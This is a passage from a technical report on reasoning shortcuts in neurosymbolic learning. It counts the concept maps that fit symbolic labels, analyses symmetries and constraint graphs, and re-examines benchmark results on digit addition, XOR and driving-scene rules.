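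The count also does not give the probability that training finds a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues tested this setting with extractors that read all concepts together and data that contained every combination. They trained models from different random starting points until 30 of them fit the labels almost perfectly. On the XOR of three bits, all of these models had learned a shortcut, whether they used DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss or Logic Tensor Networks. On digit addition, the shares that had learned a shortcut were 96.7%, 82.9% and 100% respectively. If training picked one of the optimal maps at random, the chance of getting the intended one in digit addition would be about 1 in 4.7 × 10⁷⁸. About 1 in 30 of the DeepProbLog models and 1 in 6 of the Semantic Loss models learned it. Training clearly favours some maps over others, but in this experiment the preference was far too weak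 to make the concepts reliable.

Training can also favour the wrong maps. In the BDD-OIA experiments, DeepProbLog sent all the true concept vectors with certain labels to a single learned vector, and Marconato and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their experiment with XOR and addition. Such maps are a tiny minority of the optimal ones. In digit addition, they send all pairs with the same sum to one of those pairs, and only about 1.3 × 10¹² of the 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ optimal maps do this. But a network may find them easy to learn, because it only has to recognise the sum. The formula gives equal weight to an optimal map that sends the ten pairs with the sum 9 irregularly to pairs with that sum, but a network would have to memorise it.

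Weighting all maps equally sometimes matches what models learn. In the benchmark paper, Bortolotti and colleagues trained models on the XOR of four bits, with a separate network for each bit. DeepProbLog reached 99% label accuracy but only 51% concept accuracy. They interpret this as a sign that the models favour neither the intended solution nor the shortcut. Flipping an even number of bits leaves the label unchanged, so there are eight optimal maps: the identity, six that flip two bits and one that flips all four. Choosing among these at random would give an average concept accuracy of 50%. The maps are equally hard to learn here, since recognising a 0 and calling it 1 is no harder than calling it 0.

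The formula also counts every shortcut equally, however wrong it is. Of the 26 shortcuts for OR, six misread one of the four scenes, 12 misread two, and eight misread all three scenes with a hazard. Even shortcuts that misread the same scene can have different consequences. For example, two maps might misread only the scene with both a pedestrian and a red light, one reporting just the pedestrian and the other just the red light. If an ambulance is allowed to pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians, it would still stop in that scene with the first map but not with the second.

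## Symmetries in the knowledge base

Some shortcuts only rename the concepts, while others lose information. The XOR of two bits has both kinds. An extractor that flips both bits only renames them, since anyone who knows about the flip can undo it. One that always reports 0 for the first bit and the label for the second loses information, since the true bits can't be recovered from its output. The shortcuts that only rename come directly from the rules.

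### Relabellings that leave every label unchanged

A *symmetry* of the knowledge is a one-to-one function σ from the set of concept vectors onto itself that leaves every label unchanged, so that β(σ(g)) = β(g) for every concept vector g.

This is the equation for an optimal map, so if the extractor can learn any function, every symmetry except the identity is a shortcut. Each of these shortcuts gets at least two concept vectors wrong, because a one-to-one relabelling cannot change only one.

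The symmetries form a *group*, because applying two in a row or undoing one gives another symmetry. This relies on full coverage. Suppose the pairs (8, 0) and (9, 9) are missing from the training data for digit addition. Exchanging (3, 5) with (8, 0) fits the data, and so does exchanging (8, 0) with (9, 9). But doing the first exchange and then the second turns (3, 5) into (9, 9), which has the wrong sum.

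With full coverage, a symmetry can shuffle the n(y) concept vectors with label y in n(y)! ways. The number of symmetries is therefore the closed form for optimal maps with n(y)! in place of n(y)^n(y):

Π n(y)!, multiplied over every label y.

All other optimal maps merge at least two concept vectors into one. The table separates the two kinds for an unrestricted extractor.

| Rule | Optimal maps | Symmetries, including the identity | Maps that merge vectors |
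|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 16 | 2! × 2! = 4 | 12 |
| OR of two bits | 27 | 1! × 3! = 6 | 21 |
| Go or stop, three concepts | 823,543 | 1! × 7! = 5,040 | 818,503 |
| Sum and product of two digits | about 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2⁴⁵, about 3.5 × 10¹³ | almost all |
| Sum of two digits | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ | almost all |

For XOR, an optimal map can keep the two vectors with a given label fixed, swap them, or send both to either one, which gives four options per label and 16 maps in total. Only keeping and swapping are invertible, so 2 × 2 = 4 of the 16 maps are symmetries. The other 12 merge the two vectors of at least one label. Symmetry therefore explains only the invertible shortcuts, which are a tiny share of the total in larger tasks.

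A reconstruction penalty during training discourages only concept maps that merge distinct concept vectors. For XOR, it can reduce the 16 optimal maps to 4 at best.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* uses a task in which a network reads one digit from 0 to 5. The label records only whether the digit is 0, is 1 or 2, or is 3, 4 or 5. The symmetry group has 1! × 2! × 3! = 12 elements, while there are 1 × 4 × 27 = 108 optimal maps. The paper identifies each confusion set with an *orbit*, the set of concept vectors that the symmetries can produce from a given one. The orbit of 0 contains only 0, so the labels identify that digit, while the orbit of 4 is {3, 4, 5}. A map that reads 3, 4 and 5 all as 3 is not a symmetry, but it keeps every digit within its orbit.

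In this setting, checking for symmetries settles whether the concepts are identifiable. Exchanging two concept vectors that share a label is a symmetry. So if the identity is the only symmetry, each label has only one concept vector, and the identity is the only optimal map.

### Mappings from network outputs to concept labels

That simple test fails for a network that reads each object separately, because such a network cannot swap two pairs of digits without changing other pairs. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, analyses this case.

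Their central object is a mapping φ from a set N of network outputs to a set S of concept labels. In their digit examples, n₃ stands for whatever the network outputs when given a 3, and φ(n₃) is the digit the system assigns to that output. So φ is a *value map*, a function from the true values of one concept to its learned values. The intended mapping φ* sends n₀ to 0, n₁ to 1 and so on.

Each type of training example gives an equation. If the data contain images of a 0 and a 3 with the label 3, then φ(n₀) + φ(n₃) must equal 3. A mapping is *valid* if it satisfies every equation, and any valid mapping other than φ* is a shortcut. The equations depend on both the rule and which digit pairs occur in the data, since a missing pair contributes no equation.

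Takemura, Inoue and Nishino restrict most of their analysis to *bijections*, mappings that use every concept label exactly once, because they reason that a classifier should give each output its own label. A real network need not obey this, so the restriction can hide shortcuts. Their MNIST-Half example uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The intended mapping is the only bijection that satisfies all four sums. Without the restriction, a network could also read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right.

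The effect is larger for the even-odd addition task with 16 pairs of digits. The paper's solver finds 35 shortcuts, which together with the intended map match the corrected count of 36 optimal maps. Only one of the shortcuts is a bijection. It adds 5 to every digit and keeps only the last digit of the result, so 0 becomes 5 and 6 becomes 1. The sum 0 + 6 becomes 5 + 1, which is also 6, and the other sums in the data are unchanged too.

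### Discrimination

The simplest way to look for a shortcut is to swap two concept labels in a valid mapping and check whether the equations still hold. The paper calls a set of constraints *discriminative* if no such swap produces another valid mapping.

Discrimination is necessary for the intended mapping to be unique. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that φ* is the only valid mapping, and pick any two concept labels.
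2. Since φ* is a bijection, it uses both labels, so swapping them gives a different mapping.
3. The only valid mapping is φ*, so the swapped one is not valid.
4. This holds for every pair of labels, so the constraints are discriminative.

The second step requires φ* to be a bijection. If φ* left two labels unused, swapping them would leave the mapping unchanged and therefore still valid.

In MNIST-Half, swapping 2 and 3 preserves 2 + 3 = 5 but breaks 2 + 4 = 6, because 3 + 4 = 7. With ten digits there are only 45 swaps of φ* to try, and if any of them preserves every equation, a shortcut exists. If none does, there may still be a shortcut that changes more than two labels at once. In even-odd addition, the two valid bijections disagree on all ten digits, so no single swap leads from one to the other, and discrimination holds even though the concepts are not identifiable.

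### Four outputs and two sums

The paper's first example has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, the concept labels 0 to 3, and two equations:

φ(n₀) + φ(n₃) = 3 and φ(n₁) + φ(n₂) = 3.

The *constraint graph* has a node for each output and an edge between any two outputs that share an equation. Here it has two connected components, {n₀, n₃} and {n₁, n₂}.

Two pairs of labels add up to 3, namely 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. The outputs n₀ and n₃ can take either pair in either order, which gives four choices. The other two outputs must then take the remaining pair, in either order. This makes 4 × 2 = 8 valid bijections, of which seven are shortcuts. Writing each mapping as the labels of n₀, n₁, n₂ and n₃, they are:

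- (0, 1, 2, 3), the intended mapping, and (0, 2, 1, 3);
- (3, 1, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 1, 0);
- (1, 0, 3, 2) and (1, 3, 0, 2);
- (2, 0, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 0, 1).

Discrimination fails because swapping 1 and 2 turns the intended mapping into (0, 2, 1, 3). Allowing merges would add eight more mappings, such as (0, 0, 3, 3), since both components could then use the same pair of labels.

Adding the constraint φ(n₁) = 1 forces φ(n₂) = 2 through the second equation, but n₀ and n₃ can still map to 0 and 3 or to 3 and 0. Two valid bijections therefore remain, as the worked example in the extended version of the paper shows. The introduction gives four, which is the number that remain if two inputs may share an output. Fixing the output for n₀ or n₃ as well leaves only the intended mapping.

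### Three outputs in a cycle

The paper's other main example shows that a connected graph and discrimination together are still not enough. It has three outputs, the concept labels 0, 1 and 2, and two successor constraints modulo 3, where the successor of 2 is 0:

φ(n₁) ≡ φ(n₀) + 1 and φ(n₂) ≡ φ(n₁) + 1 (mod 3).

The graph is connected because n₁ appears in both constraints. Choosing a label for n₀ determines the other two, so there are three valid mappings: (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Any two of them disagree on all three outputs. Swapping two labels changes only two outputs, so it never turns one valid mapping into another. Discrimination therefore holds, even though two of the three mappings are shortcuts.

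The shortcuts come from a rotation that replaces 0 with 1, 1 with 2, and 2 with 0. Applying it to the intended mapping once gives (1, 2, 0), twice gives (2, 0, 1), and three times gives the intended mapping again. The constraints only relate each output to the next, so they still hold when every label is rotated. A constraint that fixes any one output at its intended value removes both shortcuts.

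### No symmetry does not mean one solution

For mappings of this kind, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino define the *automorphism group* as the set of permutations of the concept labels that turn every valid bijection into a valid bijection. In the modulo-3 example, the group contains the identity and the two rotations. In the four-output example, it contains the eight permutations that keep 0 paired with 3 and 1 paired with 2. In both examples, the valid bijections form a single orbit under this group.

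A group that contains only the identity is called *trivial*. The paper proves that if the group is trivial, no permutation in it relates two different valid mappings. This follows from the definition and does not show that only one valid mapping exists. The group includes only permutations that keep every valid mapping valid, so a permutation that turns the intended mapping into a shortcut may be outside it.

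This happens in the modulo-3 example if the labels also rule out n₀ being a 2. This constraint removes the shortcut (2, 0, 1) and leaves the intended mapping (0, 1, 2) and the shortcut (1, 2, 0). The rotation still turns (0, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 0), but it turns (1, 2, 0) into (2, 0, 1), which is no longer valid. The reverse rotation also fails, because it turns (0, 1, 2) into (2, 0, 1). The automorphism group is now trivial, the graph is connected and discrimination holds, but the shortcut (1, 2, 0) remains.

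The symmetry group also does not describe shortcuts that merge concepts. MNIST-Half has two such shortcuts, but its group is trivial because only one bijection is valid.

The paper leaves open which conditions are sufficient for uniqueness and calls this its most pressing question. It suggests that two properties matter: connectivity, which prevents separate parts of the graph from being rearranged independently, and the strength of the constraints, which the paper does not define precisely. Connectivity alone does not decide uniqueness. The MNIST-Half graph is disconnected, but its intended mapping is still the only valid bijection, because the sums 5 and 6 both involve n₂ and leave no other way to assign the labels 2, 3 and 4. The modulo-3 graph is connected and has shortcuts. Without a sufficient condition, the reliable way to establish uniqueness is to use a solver to check that no second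 valid mapping exists.

### Which relabellings to allow

Each element of the automorphism group applies the same permutation of one shared set of labels to every output. That suits digits, but many tasks have concepts of different types. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, examined this case on CLE4EVR, a benchmark in which a rule compares the colour, shape and material of two rendered objects. CLE4EVR has two colours, three shapes and two materials, so no natural permutation acts on all of them.

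Xu first made the definition fit by numbering the values of each attribute from 0, so that a colour, a shape and a material all shared the number 0. Twelve concept vectors satisfy the rule that the two objects match. With this numbering, 60 of the 66 pairs of these vectors appeared unrelated by any symmetry. The one non-trivial symmetry swapped red with blue, rubber with metal, and cubes with stars, but left toroids unchanged. Listing the shapes in a different order in the configuration file could make it leave cubes or stars unchanged instead, so the result reflected the numbering rather than the rule.

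Xu then let each attribute of each object have its own permutation. This enlarged the group to 2! × 3! × 2! = 24 symmetries, which put all 12 vectors in one orbit. In general, the allowed relabellings should match what the extractor can do. If one network reads the colour of both objects, both must share the same permutation of colours, but if each object has a separate network, the permutations could differ.

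Separate permutations of each concept's values still miss some shortcuts. Under the rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", swapping the two concepts preserves every label, but it exchanges their positions rather than permuting the values of either one. The only nontrivial value permutations flip yes and no for one or both concepts, and none of them preserves the labels. The group of value symmetries is therefore trivial, although three of the four possible scenes share the label "stop".

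Xu also searched the rules for the BDD-OIA driving scenes as the rsbench code implements them, with 20 independent yes-or-no concepts. For each of the eight possible combinations of actions, only flipping "follow", the concept for following the traffic ahead, leaves the actions unchanged. The formula for moving forward requires a green light, "follow" or a clear road. But the rules allow the car to move forward only when the road is clear, so "follow" never affects the outcome. Under these rules, no number of action labels can teach a network what "follow" means.

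### Breaking a symmetry with another rule

An added rule breaks a symmetry if it holds in every real scene but fails in some scene after the relabelling. Suppose the car that stops for a pedestrian or a red light also has a concept for green lights, which does not affect the action. Exchanging the names "pedestrian" and "red light" is a symmetry. A rule that a red and a green light are never on together breaks it. The exchange turns a scene with a pedestrian and a green light into one with a red light and a green light. The rule excludes that concept vector for every label, so the exchange no longer fits the data.

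The rule has less effect on the full set of optimal maps. Six of the eight concept vectors can occur in reality. If all six appear in the data and the extractor is unrestricted, the number of optimal maps falls from 6⁴ × 2² = 5,184 to 4⁴ × 2² = 1,024. One of the remaining maps swaps pedestrians with red lights and never reports a green light, so it satisfies the new rule in every scene. Annotating green lights in the training data rules out this map and leaves 27. All 27 are correct whenever there is a green light and differ only in the three stopping scenes without one. If, in addition, each of the three detectors can respond to only one thing in the scene, only the intended map remains.

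Adding a rule can also make a concept less identifiable. Xu removed impossible concept vectors from the driving rules, such as those with a red and a green light together or a lane both present and absent. This cut the number of concept vectors consistent with each combination of actions by a factor of 2.6 to 6.7. But for the four combinations in which the car moves forward, flipping "green light" no longer changed the actions, because the concept had mattered there only in the impossible scenes with both lights on. It still mattered for the four combinations in which the car stops, so the flip did not become a symmetry of the whole knowledge base.

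Sometimes no true rule of this kind exists. If all four combinations of two bits occur in the data, any rule that excludes one of them is false, so only a rule that produces a further label can break the symmetries of XOR. To break all of them, that rule must treat the two bits differently. Adding the AND of the bits as a label reduces the four symmetries to two, because the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) still have the same labels and can be exchanged. Adding the first bit as a label would remove that exchange. Similarly, 2⁴⁵ symmetries remain when digit addition also has the product as a label, because swapping the two digits changes neither their sum nor their product.

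In other cases a true rule exists, but the language of the knowledge base cannot express it. *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses EL++, the logic behind large ontologies such as the Gene Ontology and the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT. EL++ keeps reasoning fast by leaving out "or" and "not". It can express that no digit is both a two and a four, but not that every even digit is a zero, two, four, six or eight.

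This gap weakens the training signal. Suppose the ontology contains the rules "every two is even", "every four is even" and so on. The label "not even" then rules out the five even digits. But if an image is labelled only "even", an extractor that reports no digit violates none of these rules. Moose compiles the ontology into a circuit that scores the network's predictions. To close the gap, Mashkova and colleagues add *closure* clauses to the circuit, outside the ontology language, for families of concepts that the user declares to be exhaustive.

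Closure clauses require the extractor to choose a member of the family, but they do not distinguish between its members. A network that swaps twos and fours still satisfies both the clause for even digits and the label "even". Breaking that symmetry requires a rule or label that separates the two digits, such as a sum in which only one of them appears.

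## Which concept combinations the training data must contain

An extra rule or label can separate two concepts only if the training data contain a concept combination in which the difference between them affects the label. A developer who knows which combinations occur can work out which concepts remain ambiguous. For sums of two digits, they can do this with a small drawing.

### What one missing combination changes

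Each concept vector in the support adds one condition to the count of optimal maps, and each missing vector removes one. If the extractor can learn any map, the number of optimal maps is

N^m × Π n(β(g)), multiplied over every g in the support.

Here N is the number of concept vectors, m is the number missing from the data, and n(β(g)) is the number of vectors that share the label of g. A vector that appears in the data can be mapped to any vector with the same label, and a missing one can be mapped to any vector. Bortolotti and colleagues' version overcounts in the same way as their closed form for full coverage.

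For the XOR of two bits, full coverage leaves 16 optimal maps. If the pair (1, 1) is missing from the data, it can map to any of the four pairs instead of two, so the count rises to 32. Each further missing pair doubles the count, up to all 256 maps when there are no data.

A missing vector increases the count more when fewer other vectors share its label. In digit addition, leaving out the pair (4, 5) multiplies the count by 10, because ten pairs add up to 9. Leaving out (9, 9) multiplies it by 100, because no other pair adds up to 18.

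Bortolotti and colleagues show the same effect with three bits and a more restricted extractor. Their counts match a setting with three detectors, each of which responds to a different bit and can keep it, flip it, always report 0 or always report 1. This allows 3! × 4³ = 384 maps. If the label is the AND of the bits, one example with three 1s leaves 48 maps, because every detector must report a 1 as a 1. One example with the label 0 leaves 336, because it excludes only the maps that report three 1s for that example. All eight examples leave six maps, which differ only in the order of the bits. For XOR, one example leaves 192 maps and all eight leave 24.

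When the extractor is unrestricted, adding a combination to the training data constrains only how the extractor reads that combination. Of the 32 maps for XOR without (1, 1), four read the other three pairs correctly. The remaining 28 misread at least one of those pairs, and adding (1, 1) to the data does not rule out any of these misreadings. Adding combinations improves the reading of those already in the data only if the architecture links the combinations, as it does when one network reads every digit.

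### A toy task with four digits

The example with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 from the beginning of the report has such a network. Its value map a gives the reading of each digit, and the two sums require

a(4) + a(5) = 9 and a(3) + a(2) = 5.

Ten ordered pairs of digits sum to 9 and six sum to 5, so 60 value maps fit both sums. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues add the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 and conclude that no shortcut remains. The table shows what each example contributes.

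| Sums in the training data | Value maps that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 | 60 |
| 4 + 5, 3 + 2 and 5 + 5 | 6 |
| 4 + 5, 3 + 2 and 5 + 3 | 6 |
| 4 + 5, 3 + 2, 5 + 5 and 5 + 3 | 1 |

The sum 5 + 5 = 10 forces a(5) = 5 and therefore a(4) = 4, but a(3) and a(2) can still be any two digits that add up to 5.

Adding the sum 5 + 3 = 8 instead also links the two original examples. If the network classifies a 5 as t, it must classify a 4 as 9 − t, a 3 as 8 − t and a 2 as t − 3. These values are all digits only if t is from 3 to 8, so six maps fit the three sums. For example, when t = 6, the network classifies 5, 4, 3 and 2 as 6, 3, 2 and 3.

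Adding either 5 + 5 or 5 + 3 leaves six maps. All six read 4 and 5 correctly after 5 + 5, but after 5 + 3 each of the five shortcuts misreads all four digits.

These counts cover only the digits 2 to 5. The other six digits never appear, so the network can assign each of them any of ten values. Including them in the task multiplies all four counts by a million.

Extra labels on the same images can also help, though less than the overview suggests. If the data also record whether the first digit is greater than the second, 15 of the 60 maps remain. If they record the product instead, four maps remain, although the overview states that only the intended one fits. A network can swap 4 and 5 and still get 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 × 4 = 20, and it can swap 3 and 2 in the same way. Adding the sum 5 + 3 = 8 then removes the three unintended maps.

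### A test for sums

The toy task suggests a general method for addition with one shared digit network. Let d(v) = a(v) − v be the error on digit v.

1. If the data contain the pair (u, v), then a(u) + a(v) = u + v, so d(u) + d(v) = 0. An error of d on one digit forces an error of −d on the other.
2. Draw a graph with a vertex for each digit and an edge for each pair in the data. Along any path in this graph, the error changes sign at every step.
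3. Suppose that a connected component contains a cycle with an odd number of edges. Going once round the cycle changes the sign an odd number of times, so d = −d, and the error is 0 for every digit in the component. A digit paired with itself counts as a cycle with one edge.
4. A component without an odd cycle splits into two sides, A and B, so that every edge joins a digit in A to one in B. If every digit in A has the error d and every digit in B has the error −d, all the sums are correct.
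5. The only limit on d is then that every reading must be a digit from 0 to 9.

The last step gives the number of value maps for a component without an odd cycle:

1 + min(9 − max A, min B) + min(min A, 9 − max B).

The first minimum is the largest possible increase for the digits in A, and the second is the largest possible decrease. In the toy task with the sum 5 + 3, A = {2, 5} and B = {3, 4}, so the formula gives 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. For the task with the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, it gives 2, which matches the published count. A digit that never appears has ten possible readings, and the total count is the product of the counts for all components.

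Even without an odd cycle, the range from 0 to 9 can sometimes identify the digits in a component. If 0 and 9 are on the same side, a positive error would push 9 above the range and a negative one would push 0 below it. The sums 0 + 5 and 5 + 9 therefore identify all three of their digits. For sums of two digits, the digits in a component have a unique reading exactly when the component has an odd cycle or has 0 and 9 on the same side. This settles, for this case, the question of sufficient conditions that *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* leaves open in general.

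The test also shows that a few digit pairs can be enough. There are 55 different pairs, because the order of the two images does not matter to a shared network. In their 2023 appendix, Marconato and colleagues point out that the ten pairs of equal digits suffice. Nine pairs can also be enough, for example 5 paired with each of the other digits. Eight pairs are never enough, because a graph with ten vertices and eight edges has at least two components without cycles, and only one of them can contain both 0 and 9.

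Even a large number of pairs can fail to determine the value map. Suppose the data contain all 25 pairs that combine a digit from 0 to 4 with one from 5 to 9. The graph is connected, but it has no odd cycle, and 0 and 9 are on opposite sides, so six value maps fit the data.

Checking that every label occurs is not enough either. Bortolotti and colleagues write that if the training set covers all sums from 0 to 18, the only remaining shortcuts come from the order of the digits, which is true if the data contain every pair. But a training set can include every sum and every digit while pairing 2 only with 7 and 7 only with 2. The other digits can give all the sums except 9, and 2 + 7 gives 9. The network can then read 2 and 7 as any two digits that add up to 9.

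The graph test works only for sums of two digits. Sums of three digits give equations such as d(u) + d(v) + d(w) = 0, which do not correspond to edges, although ten independent equations still force all ten errors to 0. Other rules need their own analysis. If one network reads both bits of an XOR, swapping 0 and 1 gives the correct label for all four combinations, so even training on all of them does not identify the bit values. With three bits, the swap changes the label, and Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that two of the eight combinations, 000 and 001, are enough to identify both values.

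### Two benchmarks by hand

The graph for MNIST-Half, with its sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, has two components. The first contains 0 and 1 and has an odd cycle, because 0 is paired with itself, so both digits must be read correctly. The second contains 2, 3 and 4 and has no odd cycle. If 3 and 4 have the error d, then 2 has the error −d. The largest possible output is 4, so 4 cannot increase and 2 can increase by at most two, which means d can be 0, −1 or −2. The value 0 gives the intended map, and the other two values give the two shortcuts that merge digits.

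If the network could output any digit from 0 to 9, six maps would fit the same four sums. With either set of outputs, every shortcut maps two different digits to the same one, so a perfect reconstruction penalty would leave only the intended map. Adding a fifth sum, such as 3 + 4 or 0 + 2, would also rule out the shortcuts.

In MNIST-EvenOdd, the task with 16 pairs, no digit is paired with itself. The eight sums listed in the 2023 appendix, each in both orders, form two paths in the graph, 0–6–4–8–2 and 5–1–9–3–7, so there is no odd cycle. Every pair also combines a digit from 0 to 4 with one from 5 to 9. A network can therefore raise all the low digits and lower all the high digits by the same amount k without changing any sum. Because digits must stay between 0 and 9, k can range from 0 to 5 in each path.

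| k | Readings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Readings of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 | 5, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 |

The data do not connect even digits with odd ones, so the network can combine any row for the even digits with any row for the odd digits, which gives all 6 × 6 = 36 maps. The only shortcut that is a bijection has k = 5 for both groups, so it swaps even and odd digits.

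Adding a single sum to the training data could remove all 35 shortcuts, but only for some sums. The sum 0 + 1 = 1 joins the two paths and puts 0 and 9 on the same side, which leaves only the intended map. The sum 4 + 5 = 9 also joins the paths, but it again pairs a low digit with a high one, so six maps remain, including one that swaps even and odd digits.

### What trained networks learned from the 16 pairs

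In their 2023 experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd, Marconato and colleagues trained each method ten times, and in every run a single network read both digits. They also tested three additions to the training objective: concept labels for the digits 4 and 9, a reconstruction penalty, and an entropy term that rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often. The table gives the average F1 scores for labels and concepts, in that order.

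| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| With reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| With entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| With labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| With labels and entropy | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| With all three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

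All three methods had concept scores close to 0 when trained on sums alone. The table of shifts implies such scores if k is nonzero in both groups, because a nonzero shift misreads every digit in its group. Of the 36 maps, 25 misread all ten digits. If training picked among the 36 at random, ten runs would all pick from these 25 only about 3% of the time, so the choice was probably not random.

The confusion matrices show that DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three of the ten digits in the runs with the best label scores. Only two of the 36 maps do this. One reads every digit as 2, 4 or 6, and the other as 3, 5 or 7. Three is the minimum, since two digits cannot produce all three labels, 6, 10 and 12. Training seems to have favored the maps that use the fewest digits, as in the earlier experiments where models collapsed many concepts into a few.

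The benchmark paper reports a similar result. Its collapse score measures the share of possible concept values that a model never uses. On MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks scored 0.70, meaning three digits in use, and DeepProbLog scored 0.61, or about four. However, Logic Tensor Networks had a label F1 score of only 0.66 in that experiment, so many of those runs did not reach an optimal map.

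Reconstruction and entropy both discourage maps that use few digits, but neither can rule out the exchange of even and odd digits, because it uses all ten. With the entropy term, DeepProbLog's label score rose to 98.1 while its concept score stayed at 0.1.

Concept labels for 4 and 9 should be enough in theory, because each component contains one of them and each forces k = 0. In practice they were not enough on their own. DeepProbLog misread even the 4s and 9s that had concept labels. For Logic Tensor Networks, concept labels interfered with the main objective, and the hyperparameter search gave them a weight of only 0.01. These are optimisation failures, since the training objective had a unique best solution that the networks did not reach. Adding the entropy term brought both methods much closer to that solution.

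The Semantic Loss learned 4 and 9 correctly but misclassified other digits. Marconato and colleagues attribute its weaker results to its separate label-prediction network, which can learn the sums even when the extracted digits do not add up to them.

### Combinations that never occur in training

*Compositional generalisation* means handling new combinations of familiar parts. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026) defines it for a test in which each part is as frequent as in training but none of the combinations occurred in training. A network can fail to learn what a part is even when that part is common in training. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the 6,720 training examples contain every digit many times, yet the networks trained on sums alone misread almost all of the digits.

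When one network reads each digit separately, testing it on new combinations can expose the shortcut without any concept labels. A network that exchanges even and odd digits reads 0 + 1 as 5 + 6 and predicts 11. It gets the sum right for the 50 of 100 pairs that combine a low and a high digit, and it is off by 10 for the rest. The two maps that use only three digits give the right sum for 24 pairs, including the 16 from training. But anyone who can obtain sums for new pairs can also train on them, and the graph test shows which pairs to choose.

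A network that classifies each image separately and gets the digits 0 to 9 right also gets every new pair right. An extractor that processes both images together can be right on every pair in the support and wrong on other pairs. In the XOR task without (1, 1), three of the 32 optimal maps are right on the support and wrong on (1, 1).

The problem is much larger for digits. An unrestricted extractor trained on the 16 pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd has about 2.5 × 10¹⁸² optimal maps, compared with 36 for the shared digit network. Of the unrestricted extractor's optimal maps, 100⁸⁴ = 10¹⁶⁸ classify all 16 training pairs correctly and differ only on the other 84 pairs.

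Similar gaps occur outside arithmetic. In the benchmark's version of CLE4EVR, an image is positive if at least two objects have the same colour and shape. Bortolotti and colleagues note that a model can merge colours or shapes if some combinations never appear, such as a pink ring with a grey sphere. To rule out a network that merges pink and grey but is otherwise correct, the data need a negative image with a pink object and a grey object of the same shape. If the shapes differ, merging the colours does not change the predicted label.

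They add that once all colours and shapes appear, the only remaining shortcuts assign one object's attributes to the other. But a network could also swap the names of pink and grey in every image. Two objects match after this swap exactly when they matched before, so no image can rule it out.

For an unrestricted extractor, concept labels on the training pairs determine the concepts only on those pairs. Annotating both digits in all 16 training pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd would fix the digits the extractor assigns to those pairs but add no constraint on the other 84.

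## Encoding each object separately

An extractor that processes both images together can classify a 4 differently depending on the digit next to it. A network that processes one image at a time cannot, so it can learn far fewer concept maps, and for some rules only the intended map fits the labels.

### From one concept map to a value map per object

Suppose that the input consists of k parts, such as k digit images, and that each part shows one object with m possible values. A *per-object encoder* computes its reading of each part from that part alone. If its concept map α is deterministic, α splits into k value maps:

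α(g₁, …, g_k) = (a₁(g₁), …, a_k(g_k)).

1. The pixels of part i depend on the value g_i and on style, but not on the values of the other objects.
2. Changing the other values therefore leaves the encoder's reading of part i unchanged.
3. So the reading is a function of g_i alone, and this function is the value map a_i.

If one shared network processes every part, and the same kinds of image appear in every position, all the value maps are equal. A handwritten 4 is then assigned the same value on the left as on the right. Marconato and colleagues call an extractor *disentangled* if its map splits into a separate map for each part. Disentanglement differs from assuming that concept probabilities multiply given the input, since a network can meet that assumption while each of its outputs depends on the whole image.

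For two digits, an unrestricted extractor can learn 10²⁰⁰ maps, two separate networks can learn 10¹⁰ each, or 10²⁰ combinations, and a shared network can learn 10¹⁰. For two bits, the numbers are 256, 16 and 4. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues give 16 candidate maps for XOR but use the same function for both bits. The figure of 16 fits two separate networks, while a shared network has four candidates: keep the bit, flip it, always report 0, or always report 1.

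### Recounting the optimal maps

**XOR of two bits.** Write ⊕ for XOR. With full coverage, an optimal map must satisfy a₁(g₁) ⊕ a₂(g₂) = g₁ ⊕ g₂ for all four pairs, which is the same as

a₁(g₁) ⊕ g₁ = a₂(g₂) ⊕ g₂.

The left side depends only on g₁ and the right side only on g₂. They are equal for every combination, so both equal the same constant. If the constant is 0, both networks read their bits correctly, and if it is 1, both flip them. Only these two of the original 16 maps remain. Each map applies the same value map in both positions, so sharing the network does not remove the flip.

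**OR of two bits.** Only the pair (0, 0) has the label 0, so both networks must map 0 to 0. When one bit is 1 and the other is 0, the label is 1 and the network given the 0 outputs 0, so the other network must map 1 to 1. The number of concept maps that fit the labels falls from 27 to 1. The proof does not need the pair (1, 1).

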